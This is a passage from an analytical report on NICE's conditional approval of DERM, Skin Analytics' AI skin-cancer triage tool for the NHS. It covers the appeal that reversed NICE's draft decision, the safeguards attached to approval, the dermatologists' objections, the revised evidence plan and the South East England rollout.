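On 23 December NICE announced that it had received requests for resolution and suspended publication. Resolution is its procedure for complaints that it has not followed its published process. NICE does not say in the final guidance who made the requests, and its document list includes no papers from the resolution panel. Skin Analytics had argued during the consultation that the committee had not weighed risks against benefits as the process required, but that alone does not show that the company made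 one of the requests.

The panel considered whether the committee had taken proper account of users' views, the likely effects on the NHS and the proposed safeguards. It worked from the committee's earlier findings, which NICE lists in the guidance. The committee had found that patients and professionals showed some acceptance of DERM. It had also found acceptable evidence of benefit, because DERM would not miss more cancers than dermatologists and could roughly halve referrals to them. The risks were that DERM might not free capacity overall and might make mistakes on black or brown skin, but the committee had found that the NHS had ways to reduce them.

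Those findings met NICE's criteria for conditional use. The panel therefore decided that the committee had not followed the decision framework, and that following it would have led the committee to recommend DERM for NHS use while evidence was collected. NICE changed its recommendation accordingly.

The panel decided on procedural grounds. Its published reasons include no new analysis of the studies and no mention of the class III mark that DERM had gained since the draft. The reversal is therefore not evidence that DERM is more accurate than the committee had believed.

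One finding in the summary of the panel's reasoning, that DERM "would not miss more cancers", also goes further than the data. Neither comparative study tested for that, and the committee had agreed only that there was "no evidence to suggest that DERM is less sensitive" than dermatologists. The committee's more cautious wording might still have been enough for conditional use, which does not require proof.

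### The final recommendation and its conditions

On 1 May 2025 NICE recommended DERM as an option within teledermatology services for three years. It wanted answers to nearly the same questions as in the draft: how DERM compares with teledermatology alone, how accurate it is on black and brown skin, how it affects face-to-face appointments and how many lesions it can assess. But hospitals could now use DERM on NHS patients and pay for it from their normal budgets while they helped answer these questions.

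Hospitals can use DERM only if the evidence in NICE's plan is being collected, and Skin Analytics must confirm that it has agreements to collect it. DERM also needs the appropriate regulatory approval, including approval under the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, NHS England's standard for digital health products.

A healthcare professional must review the case of anyone with black or brown skin. During the consultation, Skin Analytics had warned that excluding these patients from DERM pathways could widen existing inequalities. It cited figures showing that 67% of White patients with skin cancer are diagnosed through the urgent pathway, compared with 61% of Asian patients and 49% of Black patients. NHS England proposed that both DERM and a dermatologist always assess images of black or brown skin. This loses the time saving for a few per cent of patients, but it keeps them on the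 pathway and adds to the scarce data on darker skin. NICE's requirement for professional review has much the same effect.

NICE also requires regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy, which is the responsibility of its maker, Skin Analytics. Individual hospitals do not have to monitor performance unless they agree to with the company, according to NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025). Skin Analytics has the largest dataset, but it also has a commercial interest in the results. It depends on hospitals to report what happened to patients after discharge, because DERM's output cannot show whether it missed a cancer.

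The remaining safeguards are looser. NICE tells the NHS to use additional protocols "when necessary" but does not define when that is. Its two examples are review by a healthcare professional and a national governance framework to ensure local oversight of DERM's use. The conditions do not include the texts to discharged patients or the sampled second reads that the committee heard about in July 2024.

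Skin Analytics must contact NICE every year to confirm that the evidence is being collected and analysed as planned. If the company does not meet these conditions, NICE may revise or withdraw the guidance. After three years the company should submit the evidence, and NICE will decide whether the NHS can adopt DERM routinely. NICE advises hospitals to allow for a possible change when they negotiate contracts.

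The guidance permits autonomous use for patients without black or brown skin, though NICE does not state this outright in its recommendations. It describes DERM as a tool for use with or without a second read, and requires professional review only for people with black or brown skin. Neil Daly, who founded and runs Skin Analytics, read the guidance the same way in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, writing that DERM was the only AI the NHS could deploy autonomously with core funding. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* also allows a hospital to move to autonomous use, but advises it to consider starting with a second read until it is confident in how DERM works locally.

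## Reactions, rollout and evidence collection since May 2025

NICE, the government and NHS England all presented the recommendation as a way to shorten waits. In NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, the health minister Ashley Dalton said DERM "could help us slash waiting times". Anastasia Chalkidou, who directs NICE's health technology programme, said the evaluation showed that DERM "maintains diagnostic accuracy". This was a stronger claim than the committee's, which was only that it had seen no evidence of lower sensitivity. In Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI skin cancer detection system for NHS use* (2025), Vin Diwakar, NHS England's transformation director, stressed the health service's role in funding the pilots and research that NICE considers.

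Skin Analytics emphasised autonomous use more. It had a commercial reason to do so, because DERM discharges far fewer patients when there is a second read. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* calls conditional approval "the best possible outcome" of an early value assessment.

### The dermatologists' association

The British Association of Dermatologists had resisted autonomous use for years. Its *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Interventions* (2022) welcomed AI in principle but described the technology as still in its "study phase". It warned that researchers overestimate accuracy when they leave out palms and soles or darker skin, or test only lesions already chosen for removal. It also advised hospitals to ask whether a service had become research if the AI's sensitivity and specificity changed during use. DERM's algorithm had changed in this way during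 the Birmingham and West Suffolk study.

In December 2022 the British Association of Dermatologists wrote to the heads of NHS trusts and to regional health and cancer bodies. The letter did not name DERM, but its examples came from places where Skin Analytics worked. Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) quotes it point by point. The Association argued that a consultant still had to confirm benign results, and that AI had "no legal remit" to triage urgent referrals independently. It thought software with a few categories could miss rare cancers among more than 2,000 skin diseases. It urged hospitals to invest in teledermatology instead, and pointed out that urgent referrals had risen at hospitals using AI.

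The company had a good answer on referrals. Two of the five trusts in the Association's list had used its human dermatologists without any AI, and the figures for Chelsea and Westminster predated DERM there. DERM also cannot directly change the number of GP referrals, because hospitals run it after a GP has referred the patient. The company also said it knew of no law requiring a consultant to check each result, and asked the Association to identify one.

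Skin Analytics' accuracy figures for DERM were less reassuring than they looked. In its *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023), written after the Association's second letter, the company reported that the then-current version had caught all 103 melanomas it had assessed, but in the company's larger dataset DERM missed about one in 20. The company had explained in 2022 that it found DERM's misses through the second read, which it planned to remove over the following year. Removing the second read would take away the company's main source of information about missed cancers.

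In its second letter, the Association asked who is liable when AI makes a mistake, and warned that responsibility could fall on the clinician, the hospital, the developer or whoever approved the software. In *BMA*, a response to the doctors' union's principles for AI, Skin Analytics accepts legal responsibility for DERM's decisions within its intended use. That still leaves room for dispute if, for example, a healthcare assistant photographs an ulcerated lesion that DERM's instructions exclude.

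By July 2025 the Association had changed its emphasis. The British Association of Dermatologists' *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK’s most common cancer* (2025) announced a report on how to bring diagnostic AI into the NHS safely. The Association asked for:

- a transparent regulatory framework
- investment in digital infrastructure
- clear signals from the NHS about which tools it needs
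- better access to diverse data
- training for staff

Rubeta Matin chairs the Association's AI working party, and NICE lists Matin as a member of the committee on DERM. Matin said diagnostic AI was "already here", but that the Association was "keen to see if" it could triage safely.

### NHS England's advice to hospitals

NHS England advises hospitals to obtain informed consent before DERM analyses a patient's images, and has written a template consent form and leaflets for them to adapt. It suggests that hospitals consider a second read at first and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Patients with black or brown skin should have a second read throughout the three years. NHS England says DERM's performance in this group looks similar so far, but that there have been too few cases to be sure. Skin Analytics' platform can route these patients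 to a clinician automatically, and the company says they make up 2% to 4% of the total.

On 9 December 2025 NHS England published a toolkit for hospitals introducing DERM, covering everything from planning to monitoring. According to Skin Analytics, NHS England also updated its guidance that month to recommend that trusts move to autonomous use once they have local confidence. However, the passage the company quotes states only that a site "can" move to autonomous use, which is weaker than a recommendation.

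NHS England does not say how many cases a hospital should check before it drops the second read, or how many missed cancers would be too many. Skin Analytics says the initial period helps staff learn to take good photographs and apply the exclusion criteria. A short trial can test both, but it is a poor test of whether DERM misses cancers. At the four sites that Unity Insights and Surrey evaluated, reviewers found about one cancer in every 300 benign results they checked. If a hospital with the same miss rate checked 300 benign results, it would have a better than one in three chance of finding no missed cancers.

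Hospitals also have a financial reason to keep this period short. Skin Analytics estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 by using DERM autonomously instead of with a second read. The £60,000 is about what the company would charge for its dermatologists to check 3,500 cases at £17 each.

### The evidence plan and its 2026 revision

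NICE said in May 2025 that it could not recommend DERM for routine use until three gaps in the evidence were filled. These were DERM's accuracy compared with teledermatology, its accuracy on black and brown skin, and its effect on the number of face-to-face appointments. To fill the first gap, NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) proposed a diagnostic accuracy study in which DERM and unaided teledermatologists would assess the same cases. Researchers would compare both with a reference standard, ideally the consensus of an expert panel. Follow-up could help reveal cancers that everyone had missed at first.

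In March 2026 NICE revised the plan and moved the comparison with teledermatology from essential to supporting evidence, so the committee can now recommend routine use without that comparison. Evidence on accuracy in Fitzpatrick skin types 5 and 6 and on DERM's effect on the care pathway is still essential. NICE widened the pathway evidence to include GP referral rates, biopsies, time to diagnosis or discharge, costs and the proportion of lesions DERM can assess. It also wants data from both autonomous use and use with a second read.

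NICE lists the change in its update notes without giving a reason. It raised its rating of the existing evidence comparing DERM with teledermatology from "limited evidence" to "good indirect evidence", but did not name the studies behind the higher rating. Indirect evidence usually means results from separate studies of each, whose patients may differ. On the guidance page, NICE says only that it updated the guidance to match the new plan and also updated one section on clinical practice.

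The revision makes the next review easier for DERM to pass but could also make the results harder to interpret. Discharging more people reduces appointments and shortens waits whether or not those people have cancer. Without good accuracy data, the committee could mistake a service that discharges more people with cancer for a more efficient one. NICE still lists accuracy among the data to collect for both DERM and teledermatology, but the committee no longer needs a direct comparison before it decides. NICE still expects accuracy data from any company that wants a rival product included in the review.

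#### Two ways to measure the effect

NICE now suggests a comparative cohort study instead of the diagnostic accuracy study. Researchers would follow patients at hospitals that offer DERM and at similar teledermatology services that do not, starting from the point at which DERM would normally be used. They would record patients' age, sex, ethnicity, skin type, lesion types and outcomes. They would also measure the number of appointments and biopsies, staff time and costs.

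The main risk is confounding, in which some other difference between the hospitals produces the result. Chelsea and Westminster adopted DERM because its service could not keep up with demand. If other struggling hospitals do the same, patients at DERM sites could wait longer even if DERM helps. Bias could also make DERM look better than it is. Hospitals have to supply evidence only if they agree to with Skin Analytics, so those that volunteer may be unusually well organised.

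NICE recommends matching similar patients or adjusting for their differences, for example with propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient with given characteristics would be in the DERM group, and researchers compare patients with similar scores. This method cannot correct for differences the researchers did not measure, such as how well a hospital takes photographs.

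The other option is a before-and-after study at a hospital with an established teledermatology service. Staff would count referrals, face-to-face appointments, biopsies and cancers before introducing DERM, and again once they had had time to learn the system. Comparing each hospital with itself reduces the effect of differences between hospitals, but makes the results more sensitive to changes over time. Urgent skin referrals have risen by 170% in ten years, according to the British Association of Dermatologists, so a hospital could need more appointments after adopting DERM even if the software saves work.

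In the original plan, NICE suggested addressing this by adding a similar hospital without AI as a control, or by using a stepped-wedge design, in which hospitals adopt the technology at staggered dates and those still waiting serve as the comparison. NICE left both suggestions out of the revised before-and-after study.

Staff at the four evaluation sites described the effect on capacity as "transformational", but the evaluators lacked the detailed baseline data needed to tell how much was due to DERM and how much to teledermatology. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a summary from a regional research collaboration, gives a return of £1.70 for every £1 spent on DERM in hospitals, rising to £2 without the second read. The evaluators projected a return of £2.50 for teledermatology without AI, but warned that their teledermatology data came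 disproportionately from the best services and probably inflated that figure.

#### Finding missed cancers and automation bias

NICE suggests collecting data from the national cancer registry. This would be especially useful for studying autonomous use, because researchers could look for cancers later diagnosed in people discharged on the basis of DERM's result. Skin Analytics must tell NICE about any new safety concern as soon as possible. But NICE has slightly loosened its own supervision. It originally said it "will" withdraw the guidance if the company does not meet the monitoring conditions, and now says it "may".

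A second read is a useful check only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. Reviewers may instead accept its answer too readily, a tendency called automation bias. NICE's plan suggests, but does not require, that Skin Analytics track how often DERM and clinicians disagree over time. A steady fall could mean that reviewers have started to defer to DERM, but it could also mean that staff are taking better photographs or that the company has improved the software. A hospital could distinguish between these explanations by asking dermatologists to assess some cases without seeing DERM's answer.

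### The rollout in South East England

In October 2026 Skin Analytics announced that NHS England's South East region would introduce DERM at all 18 of its trusts, starting that autumn. The rollout will run for three years and cover 9 million people, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twenty-five trusts in England were already using DERM. Neither the company nor the NHS has disclosed the value of the contract.

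According to company figures that Stanciuc reported, DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients and flagged more than 25,000 cancers. Dermatologists would have found many of those cancers anyway, so the figure does not measure how many people owe their diagnosis to DERM. Skin Analytics also says, based on its own monitoring, that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers.

The company's modelling suggests that the NHS in the South East could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment, though another part of the announcement says up to 40%. The company expects consultants to gain 13,500 hours a year, enough for some 27,000 appointments. England had more than 650,000 urgent skin referrals in 2023/24. If the South East had a proportional share of these, roughly 100,000, then 27,000 appointments would be closer to a quarter of its referrals.

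All these shares are well below the half that NICE mentioned when it published the guidance, mainly because they count different things.

| Share | Who gives it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 52% | York group | Eligible lesions that DERM alone would keep away from a dermatologist |
| Up to 33% or 40% | Skin Analytics, for the South East | Urgent referrals discharged early |
| 36% | Skin Analytics, for Chelsea and Westminster | Discharges by DERM without review |
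| Around 30% | NHS England | Cases discharged from the urgent pathway |
| 22% | Earnshaw and colleagues, in Manchester | Lesions leaving before a face-to-face appointment, with people checking discharges |

The York group's figure excludes lesions that DERM cannot assess, and including them lowers it to about 39%. The share falls further when patients have several lesions, because a single suspicious lesion keeps a patient on the pathway.

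NICE said DERM could halve referrals to dermatologists "compared to using teledermatology alone". This makes sense if every set of photographs a dermatologist reviews counts as a referral. DERM would not necessarily halve face-to-face appointments, because teledermatologists already discharge many people after reviewing their photographs.

Skin Analytics reports in *Autonomous AI* that DERM discharged 36% of patients at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust and the trust's dermatologists discharged another 18%, or 54% in total. Teledermatology alone had discharged 37%, so the share of patients needing further care fell from 63% to 46%, a reduction of about a quarter. The trust says in *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access* that autonomous use releases more than 35% of dermatologist appointments. That figure is close to DERM's own share of discharges,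 but larger than the reduction in patients needing further care.

A newer, larger figure appears in Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026), which includes a headline from 30 September about research by the same trust, according to which DERM frees "62% more dermatologist capacity". The percentage gain in capacity can be larger than the percentage cut in workload that produces it. If DERM took 38% of cases off dermatologists' lists, for example, the same staff could handle 61% more referrals.

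#### Adoption ahead of the review

The South East contract will run into 2029, while NICE's evidence period ends in May 2028. The rollout could help fill the evidence gaps if the 18 trusts start using DERM at different times and record data from before they start. Once they have all started, researchers will need to look outside the region for teledermatology services without DERM.

The government's ten-year health plan, as Skin Analytics quotes it, says AI triage "will be standard practice in dermatology pathways by 2028 to 2029", subject to NICE approval. Skin Analytics' *NHS 10-Year Health Plan* argued in July 2025 that mass adoption had to begin at once to meet this target. In January 2026, NHS England's *DERM AI* (2026) opened a consultation with suppliers of skin lesion triage tools to inform the health service's buying strategy. The health service had not yet set a budget or contract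 dates.

### New accuracy data and what the public wants

New accuracy results still come largely from the company, with the independent Manchester study the main exception in 2026. At a dermatology conference in March 2026, Helen Marsden of Skin Analytics and colleagues presented a prospective study of a version of DERM called DERM+. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) gives its sensitivity as 93.7% for melanoma, 100% for squamous cell carcinoma and 99.2% for basal cell carcinoma. The melanoma result is slightly below the 95% target in DERM's British instructions.

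Owain Jones, a GP at the University of Bristol, and colleagues asked more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs to choose between hypothetical AI tools for detecting skin cancer. The tools differed in accuracy, cost, where people would use them, whether clinical guidelines recommended them and the range of skin tones used in testing. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports that all three groups put avoiding missed cancers first, and GPs gave it the most weight. Participants also strongly supported testing on a wide range of skin tones.

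People preferred tools used by a healthcare professional in a GP surgery to tools they would use alone at home, because they wanted to be able to talk to a clinician. The experiment was about primary care, so it does not directly measure support for DERM in hospitals, where patients have already seen a GP and trained staff take the photographs. It is more relevant to DERM Zero, which Skin Analytics (2026) launched in June to make autonomous assessments using a standard smartphone. NICE's recommendation covers DERM only within teledermatology services, after a GP has made an urgent referral.
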